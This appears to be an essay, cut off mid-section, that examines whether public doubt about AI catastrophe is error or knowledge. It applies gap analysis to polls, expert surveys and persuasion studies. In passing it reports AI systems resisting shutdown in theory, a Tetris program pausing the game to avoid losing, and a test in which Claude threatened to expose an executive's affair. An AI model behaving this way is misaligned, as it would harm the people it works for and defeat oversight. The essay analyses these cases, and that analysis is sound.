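# Public Doubt About AI Catastrophe: Misconception or Legitimate Knowledge

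## What people doubt, and how gap analysis grades the doubts

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. None has happened, so people who warn of one argue from how current systems behave and how they expect the technology to develop. They include academics, campaigners and heads of AI companies. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put reducing the risk of human extinction from AI among the world's priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate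 in slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

Many people doubt warnings of AI catastrophe. They say that computers only do what people program them to do, that other dangers come first, or that AI companies are using the warnings to attract business. Anyone who wants to answer these doubts has to decide whether they are errors or knowledge. Researchers in one tradition of risk communication treat them as differences between what lay people believe and what specialists know, and have a procedure for measuring those differences. Critics of that tradition, who usually start from the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, reply that lay people may differ from specialists because they know something the specialists don't.

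### Gap analysis, step by step

Gap analysis means comparing lay beliefs about a risk with an expert model of it, and listing what is missing or wrong in the lay beliefs. Its best-known form is the mental models approach, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed about thirty years ago. A mental model, in this usage, is the web of facts, guesses and value judgements through which a person understands how something works. Investigators have since applied the approach to radon, contraceptives, vaccines, floods and much else. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) describe it in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*; Fischhoff was one of its originators. Accounts differ a little on where one step ends and the next begins, but the work comes to this:

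1. **Expert model.** Investigators ask the intended audience what decisions they face, consult specialists and the literature, and draw the causes and effects of the hazard as a diagram. Each factor gets a box. An arrow joins two boxes when knowing about one should change a prediction about the other.
2. **Open interviews.** Interviewers ask members of the audience to talk about the hazard in their own words, with the diagram as a guide to what to ask about.
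3. **Coding.** Analysts set each statement against the diagram. A statement that agrees with it is correct. Something in the diagram that the person never mentions is a gap, and a statement that contradicts the diagram is a misconception.
4. **Follow-up survey.** A questionnaire to a larger sample shows how common each gap and misconception is, and so which of them deserve space.
5. **Message.** Writers draft a text that fills the common gaps and corrects the common misconceptions, then try it out on readers and revise it.

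Suppose an interviewee says, "The companies are all racing each other, but if one of these things went wrong they'd just pull the plug." Suppose also that the expert model includes competition between developers as a cause of hasty testing, an AI system's ability to evade a shutdown, and systems that behave well in tests but differently afterwards. The coder would mark the first half of the sentence as correct and the second half as a misconception, and would record a gap because the interviewee didn't mention that systems may behave differently after testing. The resulting leaflet would explain why pulling the plug might fail.

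If the same person adds, "and anyway they only say it's dangerous to sell it," the coder has no category for the remark, because a diagram of how AI might harm people doesn't cover what those giving the warnings stand to gain. The coder must drop the remark, code it under a heading that doesn't fit, or expand the diagram.

The coder's next step depends partly on how far the team accepts the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge and would agree if given it. A team can use gap analysis without accepting this model. Morgan and Fischhoff reject the deficit model outright. They think it flatters scientists, and that the fault often lies with scientists who have failed to understand the public. In their version of gap analysis, the team also checks the diagram against the interviews. If interviewees raise a factor that the diagram lacks,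 the team adds it and, if necessary, recruits a scientist who knows about it.

Two of their cases show that the gap can be in the public's knowledge or in the experts'. Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, showed that people thought it was a lasting contaminant like the waste at a toxic dump, when householders can get rid of it fairly easily. This was a true misconception, and a harmful one, because people have little reason to test for a problem they think has no remedy. In Kenya, researchers wanted to know why poultry farmers rejected a disinfectant dip that could reduce foodborne illness. They found that consumers did not want dipped carcasses because they feared the chemicals, which the experts had not known.

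The founders' own account leaves room for the public to correct the experts, but it is less clear whether practice does. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review of research up to early 2014, describes the approach as assuming that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's. That assumption is probably safe for radon. For an event that has never occurred, much of the expert model would have to consist of forecasts, and contradicting a forecast is different from contradicting a measurement.

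Of the more than 100 articles in the review that applied the approach, only 12 designed a message and tested it, and only 5 of those assigned readers at random. According to the abstract, all 12 found a positive effect on at least some outcomes. That looks slightly generous, because the review's own table records no difference in knowledge, attitude or intention for a randomised German trial of a brochure on contraception. Knowledge was the most common outcome, and several of the tests consisted of items taken from the expert model and from the misconceptions found in earlier steps. Such results are decent evidence that gap analysis can bring people's beliefs closer to the expert model, but they can't show that the model is right.

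### Who doubts

Doubters are now a minority in the United States. On 13–15 September 2026, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*, asking how great a risk there is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%, with a margin of error of about two points. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% in neither group. More people wanted to pause AI development (48%) than to continue it for its benefits (31%).

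Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Other surveys from the same weeks found similar concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people and want to slow development without stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported Associated Press figures showing that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

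On these figures, roughly a quarter of Americans doubt the danger. That number should be treated with caution, partly because a question about concern doesn't measure belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% may reasonably tell one pollster that the risk is very small and another that they are very concerned. The research organisation Rethink Priorities made this criticism of earlier polls and asked Americans for a probability instead. It reported that in 2023, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, around 30% put it from 0 to 4% (including those at zero), and the median answer was 15%. The share of doubters was therefore 13% or around 30%, depending on where one draws the line.

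People also differ in which catastrophe they have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Most warnings about AI taking control assume that it will surpass human intelligence. Some people counted as believers in the headline figures probably picture AI as a terrible weapon in human hands, and would express doubt if a pollster described a system that escapes its makers.

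In Britain the way of asking makes an even larger difference. In December 2025 YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, close to the American figure. But when Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, only an estimated 9% of British adults named AI, and 10% named natural disasters. The YouGov survey came more than a year later and did not ask about extinction in particular, but neither difference seems big enough to explain a gap of 66 points. Most Britons probably agree that AI is a worry when asked about it but seldom think of it unprompted. More recent figures may be higher, since YouGov headlined its report after the warnings of September 2026 *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact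 of AI*.

If the deficit model were right, doubt should decline as people learn about the technology. The polls contain only rough proxies for knowledge, and the results conflict. In 2023 YouGov found that 37% of Americans who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. This fits the deficit model, provided the concern is justified. But in another YouGov survey, about the danger that any technology, including AI, might end the human race, 51% of people who had worked in the technology industry were unconcerned, compared with 45% of Americans overall. In an American study by Clearer Thinking, demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in how much people worried about AI, so doubters do not form a recognisable group that missed out on education.

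### The reasons doubters give

Polls with fixed answers show how many people doubt. The most useful source on their reasons is Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which covers the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then recruited a new sample of 1,101 American adults through the online platform Prolific and asked them whether they agreed and why, in their own words. They coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could receive several codes, and the coders went by what the person had written, not what it might imply.

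The last column below is an attempt to apply the coding step of gap analysis to each theme. It is not part of the study.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | What people said, in substance | Likely grade in a gap analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more, or are closer | None: a ranking of problems, which a diagram of AI cannot contradict |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe us out, though it may do other harm | Depends on how probable the expert model makes extinction |
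| Not yet | 21.6% | Present systems are too weak to be dangerous | Correct about the present, perhaps with a gap about the future |
| Control | 8.8% | People program it and can switch it off | Misconception |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do more good than harm, or deserves a less gloomy reception | Mostly none |
| Not capable | 5% | It has no consciousness, feelings or will | Misconception |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films | None: a remark about the people who worry |
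| Not physical | 0.6% | It has no body | Misconception |

The three themes that a coder would most readily mark as misconceptions add up to 14.4%, which is an upper limit because some comments carried more than one code. Rethink Priorities describes many of the comments about control as apparent factual confusions, and notes that advocates of AI safety often answer the points about consciousness and bodies. So at most about one doubter in seven gave a reason of the kind that gap analysis was built to correct. That figure excludes flat denials of extinction, since whether those are errors is in dispute. Some of the "not yet" comments also contained mistakes, but the largest group had made a judgement about priorities.

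That group's share is probably somewhat inflated. The statement names pandemics and nuclear war, which encourages comparison, and many comments said that AI is bad but not as bad as nuclear war. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might support action on AI while rejecting the comparison. Respondents below the median age were much more likely to mention other priorities (43.3%) than those above it (27.8%). The sample was young, with a mean age under 34, and unweighted, so an older, more representative one would probably give the theme a smaller share. The ranking itself looks real, though. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

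"Not yet" is the theme that has aged most. David Moss, who wrote the study, found it striking that respondents moved straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". He allowed that they might be assuming the missing steps, such as that AI will not become capable soon, or that there will be time to react when it does. In gap analysis this is a gap, a missing arrow between how long precautions take and when they must begin. People can still defend "not yet", but its premise has changed since the study. One respondent in 2023 complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. By September 2026 Quinnipiac's pollsters were introducing their results with a reference to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

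No study since 2023 quite replaces this one. YouGov has published open-ended interviews that an AI tool conducted with UK residents, but it sorted them by what people worry about, not by why they dismiss those worries. Of those interviewed, 32% brought up misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. These worries fit Americans' tendency to fear people using AI more than AI acting alone.

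People often do not know why they believe what they believe, and when asked they give a reason that sounds sensible. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the comments in its own data may be rationalisations after the fact, and that a person may have so many grounds for disagreeing that removing one changes nothing. This matters at the last step of gap analysis. Suppose a leaflet persuades someone that an AI system might evade a shutdown. If "they'd just pull the plug" was the real basis for the doubt, the doubt should weaken. If it was only the first reason that came to mind, the reader will score better on a knowledge test but go on doubting, perhaps for a new reason. An experiment could separate the two cases by correcting the stated belief for half the sample and then measuring the doubt itself. Rethink Priorities recommended research of this sort.

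### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the speakers

Nearly all the doubts in the table are doubts about the danger, which are beliefs about AI itself, such as "it could not do that" or "it could not do that yet". Doubts about the speakers are beliefs about the people giving the warnings, such as "they say it to sell their product". The remark about science fiction comes closest to this second kind, since it attributes the warnings to what those people have been watching. But the 342 comments from 2023 have no separate theme about anyone's motives, commercial or otherwise.

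In 2026 pollsters began asking about motives directly. About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing to make the products look more powerful or important. An opinion poll cannot settle whether that 26% are right. The change from 2023 could mean that suspicion has grown as more of the warnings have come from chief executives. The question format could also explain it, since people will tick a box for an idea that they would not have brought up themselves.

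Distrust of the industry is much wider than this suspicion of its warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the AI giants.

Most people who distrust the companies' leaders also worry about the danger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the leaders, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both views. Distrust may well add to the fear, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people one thinks unreliable. In the *Politico* poll, the 26% who see marketing and the 22% who see little or no risk are groups of similar size, but neither news report gives the overlap, so we can't tell how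 many people belong to both.

The two kinds of doubt also call for different evidence. Answering "it could not do that" requires evidence about what AI systems can do. To answer "they say it to sell their product", one has to show who is speaking, what they gain, and whether people with nothing to sell say the same. A better leaflet about AI does not address the second doubt, and may strengthen it if readers wonder who paid for the leaflet. Some remarks have elements of both doubts. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years had gone by. The respondent's conclusion is about the danger, but it is based on the record of earlier warnings.

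People can also pick up either kind of doubt from someone else. On 14 September 2026, during the *Politico* fieldwork, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The word expresses both kinds of doubt, because it implies that the story is false and that someone is spreading it. A voter who repeats it may have thought about AI for years, or may just trust the president.

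There are grounds for taking borrowed doubt seriously. NatCen, the research institute behind the British Social Attitudes survey, cites studies showing that political beliefs influence how people judge the risks of technologies from nuclear power to genetic engineering. For particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, the relationship so far looks small. It seems to be growing in the United States, although Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, but by August 2026 Republicans were the more confident party.

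A partisan gap in concern about AI ending humanity opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives became less worried, as the "hoax" remark would suggest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives might also have grown more worried if their leaders had not played the danger down, and the polls cannot rule that out. But if party loyalty explains some of the doubt among conservatives, it may equally explain some of the concern among liberals, and a communicator who discounts only the doubt is not being even-handed. Party loyalty is also not yet a very strong influence, since 60% of Trump voters in the *Politico* poll see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, compared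 with 70% of Harris voters.

If someone says "It's a hoax" in an interview, the transcript doesn't show whether they worked it out alone or heard it on the news that morning. The interviewer has to ask what makes them think so before a coder can sensibly grade the answer.

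## The case that the doubts are errors

Some reasons people give for doubting AI catastrophe rest on false premises, including the beliefs that a machine would need consciousness or feelings to be dangerous and that people can always switch it off. The view that doubts are errors is most convincing for doubts based on these two premises.

A chess program picks moves that lead towards a win. It has a goal in that thin sense, and it can beat its opponent without wanting anything. Programs also reach their goals in ways their designers did not intend. Noah Wilson, who argues on the Effective Altruism Forum for much more public outreach about AI risk, describes a program trained not to lose at Tetris that learned to pause the game just before losing. Such a program is a mindless machine, but that gives no assurance that a far more capable one would do what its makers meant.

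The argument about the off switch relies on the same thin sense of a goal. A system that is off can't finish its task, so a system able to plan around obstacles has a reason to stay on, whatever the task is. Specialists call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Wilson's example, an AI assigned to design a nuclear power plant would try to prevent a shutdown "not because it wants to live" but to complete the design.

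The argument about consciousness seems to me sound as far as it goes, because "no danger" doesn't follow from "no feelings". The argument about the switch is weaker, since it shows that a system would have a reason to resist shutdown but not that it could succeed. Still, the doubter said we can "always" switch it off, and one plausible way for a shutdown to fail is enough to refute that. The claim that we can nearly always switch it off is a forecast, which is much harder to refute.

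The "not yet" doubt can also be mistaken. Among the barriers to public engagement with extinction warnings, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A person who expects next year's AI systems to be only a small step up from last year's may be making this error, if the doubling continues.

### What a false belief costs

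Calling a false belief wisdom does not help the person who acts on it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, describe interviews from the early 1990s in which people blamed climate change on the ozone hole and aerosol cans and rarely mentioned energy use. Anyone who gave up spray cans to slow climate change was probably sincere but did very little to slow it.

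They also describe a case in which the public's error suited utility companies, which were installing smart meters so that they could charge more for electricity at peak times. Interviewees liked the meters because they expected feedback on each appliance and tips for saving power. Correcting them would presumably have made some of them less keen. So gap analysis need not win people over to what an industry wants, and a critic who defended the interviewees' beliefs as local knowledge would have left them unaware of the higher peak prices until they were billed.

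It is harder to show that better information leads to better decisions. The most impressive trial in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* tested a video on contraception and sexually transmitted disease for young women. Six months later, women who had seen the control materials were about twice as likely to test positive for disease as women who had seen the video. But the video had not raised knowledge significantly more than the control materials had. This may be because one of the controls was a book with the same content, but in that case something other than the facts made the video more effective.

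A woman who watches that video can act on it the same evening, but one person can do little about AI catastrophe except support or oppose policies. The review suggests that for technologies of this kind, attitudes may be a better measure of success than behaviour. A team that uses this measure needs to be very sure which attitude is correct. The review's nearest precedent, a brochure about nuclear energy in space, did not shift attitudes significantly more than the control text.

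### The practitioners' defence

Morgan and Fischhoff reject the deficit model and say that risk communication should inform decisions, not manipulate them. They base the message on the audience's decisions rather than the scientists' interests, so their approach aims to correct less than critics often assume. A doubter who thinks that chatbots look up their answers in a database is probably mistaken, but on this approach the mistake needs correcting only if it affects a decision the doubter has to make.

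Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give rules for conducting the interviews. Interviewers open with a question as vague as "What have you heard about smart meters?", since a more specific one would teach people the answer. They keep a neutral tone when they hear something wrong and offer no corrections until the end. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to collect the common beliefs. Two people then code the interviews independently, and they may add codes for topics the experts missed.

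Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, add two ethical conditions. First, if a topic is contested and involves values, the expert panel must include people with opposing views. Second, persuasion is defensible only when the advice suits everyone, such as an order to leave a flood zone. Whether to buy flood insurance depends on a person's preferences, so the communicator should only inform. Support for a pause in AI development seems closer to the insurance case, because people value the benefits of AI differently.

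This is a good answer to the charge of arrogance, but it leaves in place the assumption, noted in the scoping review, that the expert model is more accurate. New codes cover what interviewees add. Where an interviewee contradicts the experts, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have scientific experts read the transcripts and highlight possible misunderstandings, so the result depends on which experts do the reading. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and colleagues in which technical experts were more optimistic about AI than the public. If those experts were the benchmark, many of the people counted as having misconceptions would be those who worry about AI.

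The practitioners' remedy is a mixed panel of experts. If the panel disagreed about whether people can always switch an AI off, the expert model would have to leave the question open, and a coder could no longer mark that belief as wrong. By the practitioners' own rules, then, a belief can be treated as an error only if specialists agree about it or there is a reason to discount those who dissent.

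### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) offers a reason to discount the dissenting specialists, which is that they have not learned the relevant ideas. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience or publications, and 111 (10%) replied. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Around 100 were doctoral students and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

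Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text, and rated the statements again. Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The first ratings were as follows.

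| Statement (shortened) | Agree, all | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
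| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

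The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop self-preservation drives, thought researchers should worry, and were more likely to work on safety. Two of the most common lay doubts are almost identical in wording to beliefs in the tool cluster, and more than a third of these specialists held each of them. Coding "they'd just pull the plug" as a misconception therefore means counting the specialists who agree with it as mistaken too.

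Field thinks many doubters are wrong because they don't know the safety literature. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be just tools, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

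The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence is wrong as worded. According to the results section, 21% is the share who knew the term "well" or "a fair amount". A table in the same paper puts the share who had "never heard" or "only heard" of it at 63%, which means another 16% or so must have known a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, because the 63% includes people who had heard the name and nothing else.

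The number of safety researchers is also smaller than it looks. Field puts them at 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people out of 111. But the published shares for the four occupational groups fit a total of 86 respondents, which would mean eight safety researchers. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people.

These seven respondents matter to the correlation because they know the vocabulary and worry about AI as part of their job. Their average on the off-switch statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight, agreement among the others who knew it was a little over 20%, not 15%. That is still well below 41%, but it is based on fewer than 20 people, three or four of whom agreed.

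The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but it is at least as likely that people who are already worried read about it, just as someone with a family history of heart disease might learn what a statin is. In that case, the people who know the most AI safety terms would be the most concerned even if the literature had persuaded nobody.

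People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" reasonably well, but 51% agreed with its central claim, that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems. Academics and engineers agreed almost as readily as safety researchers did. Many of the academics and engineers evidently accepted this premise and still thought the risks overstated, so they can't have doubted the risks because they lacked it.

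The most concerned respondents in the vocabulary test knew slightly less machine learning. The inference that attributes low concern to unfamiliarity with safety concepts would also attribute their concern to unfamiliarity with how the systems work, as sceptics sometimes do. Field does not draw that conclusion, and it would be a weak one, but the evidence for it is of the same kind. Field's conclusion also describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

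I think the survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers in 2025 had not read much about AI safety, but weak evidence that reading about it would change their minds. Field directly tested whether such reading changes minds.

### What information does to belief

Field's respondents each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; and an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show an effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, roughly 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Some of the written objections were about evidence rather than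 concepts. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others disputed the extrapolation of trends.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the before-and-after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people there. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

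Responses varied with prior familiarity. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the topic before, 9 moved up and none moved down. Of the 10 self-described experts, none moved up and 2 moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the counterarguments, but the experts may equally have heard all the arguments before. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the investigators was the speaker.

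The Harvard figures don't fit Field's explanation very well. Before the talk, people who knew little about AI risk arguments gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. After it, those who had known the least were the most worried.

A larger randomised study had mixed results. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) assigned 815 Americans without a computing background to one of five reading packets. Four were neutral explainers. The fifth, called "Doomsday", combined extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on models that behave like disloyal employees. The 97 people who read it saw AI's effect on society as clearly less positive afterwards. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is harder to interpret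 because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading.

The test was inconclusive on loss of human control, probably because of the same flaw. The later questions were more extreme than the earlier ones, including one about whether humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four neutral groups. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests that the warnings raised concern about control relative to a neutral text.

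Other studies found effects ranging from large to almost none, depending on the measure. In Wilson's pilot, 79% of 100 people said a reading of about three minutes had made them more concerned. Every participant got a warning, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Twenty were friends and family, and the pilot relied on participants' own accounts of how they had changed. Wilson takes the results to support outreach and, describing conversations with sceptics, says their doubt comes from not understanding the risks.

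AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) found that reading one argument raised people's estimates of AI risk by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. The research group asked each person for an estimate before and after showing them the argument. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the results suggested this was because it cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, while the median respondent had started at 11%.

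### Why a change of mind does not prove an earlier error

A change in people's estimates after they read a warning does not by itself show that their original estimates were mistaken. In an early round of AI Impacts' survey, each argument appeared with counterarguments listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk while 7 raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. If such changes showed that the original belief was wrong, it would be too high according to the first result and too low according to the second.

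The group also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. People evidently respond to the form of an argument as well as its content, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the two effects.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 try to talk Americans out of whatever position they already held on immigration or schools. People on opposite sides of a question can't both have started from the mistaken position, so the number who changed their minds would measure how persuasive the model was, not how many people had been wrong.

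People can change their minds for good reasons without having made an error before. Someone who expects a dry day and then sees the forecast will take an umbrella, but the first expectation may have been sensible given what they knew. Most of Kestin and Soares's newcomers had never heard the case at length. In the terms of gap analysis, they had a gap, and the talk filled it with arguments from one side's best advocate, whom a moderator challenged. Whether their new estimate is nearer the truth depends on whether Soares's argument is correct, which the survey did not test.

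Better evidence of error would require a belief that can be checked independently of the persuasion, such as whether a program without feelings can pursue a goal, and a correction that persuades readers more than an equally fluent text on the other side. The correction's format also matters. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin warn that brochures contrasting "myths" with "facts" make readers more likely to remember the myths.

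### The comparison with climate denial

People who regard the doubts as errors often compare them to doubts about climate change. In the introduction to the survey, Field argues that scepticism about climate science delayed policy and that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but adds that undue alarm could do harm too. A response to Morgan and Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Science Communication?*, treats climate denial as a mental model that the evidence contradicts and attributes it to confirmation bias and to the habit of judging events likely when they come easily to mind.

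People may well judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by how easily they can recall examples, and this can bias them in either direction. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, which makes one seem unlikely, but many people can remember films about one, which can make it seem more likely.

The comparison with climate denial is much weaker when it comes to evidence. Climate scientists have 150 years of observations and models, as Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin point out, and successive Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports have grown more certain that warming is real and largely caused by humans. Someone who denies warming contradicts measurements, while someone who doubts AI catastrophe contradicts a forecast. The closer counterpart is someone who accepts that the planet is warming but doubts that this will end civilisation. That person may be wrong, but it would be odd to call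 them a "denier". Even on climate, *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* allows that fully informed citizens may disagree about what to do, as policy experts do.

The analogy is strongest on delay, which could be harmful in both cases. If the doubters are wrong about AI, there may be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards. That is a strong reason to take precautions even against a catastrophe one thinks improbable, but it doesn't affect how probable the catastrophe is.

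Some doubts about AI do contradict observations, and for those the comparison is fair. The Anthropic report in Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet described a test in which the company's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair, and models from several other companies behaved similarly. Anyone who hears this and insists that AI systems never act against the people they work for is denying a result. But it is true that the test was an artificial simulation built to push the models to their limits, and people who reply with this are disputing what the result means.

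## The case that the doubts are knowledge: the Cumbrian sheep farmers

Comparing doubters with climate deniers assumes that the specialists have their facts right. In Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists got an important fact wrong in 1986, and the sheep farmers they were advising knew things the scientists needed to know. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) tells the story using more than 50 interviews, each an hour or two long, with farmers and their wives, officials, scientists and others. Wynne argues that people who disregard scientific advice have not necessarily misunderstood it. They judge it together with the people and institutions that give it, and the farmers had reasons to judge those harshly.

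### How three weeks became 26 years

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and in the first week of May thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the cloud onto the uplands of Britain. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible, but some early measurements were worrying. On 5 May the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body with a laboratory in Cumbria, recorded 16,900 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 per kilogram of grass on the fells at Ennerdale and passed the figure to the government, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the 1,000 at which Britain took action, as Anne Nisbet (2026) recounts in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

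On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for 21 days. He told the Commons that monitoring would confirm "the expected fall in levels" and that nobody need worry about food in the shops (Hansard, 1986). The ban was a shock after six weeks of reassurance, but farmers could cope with it because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

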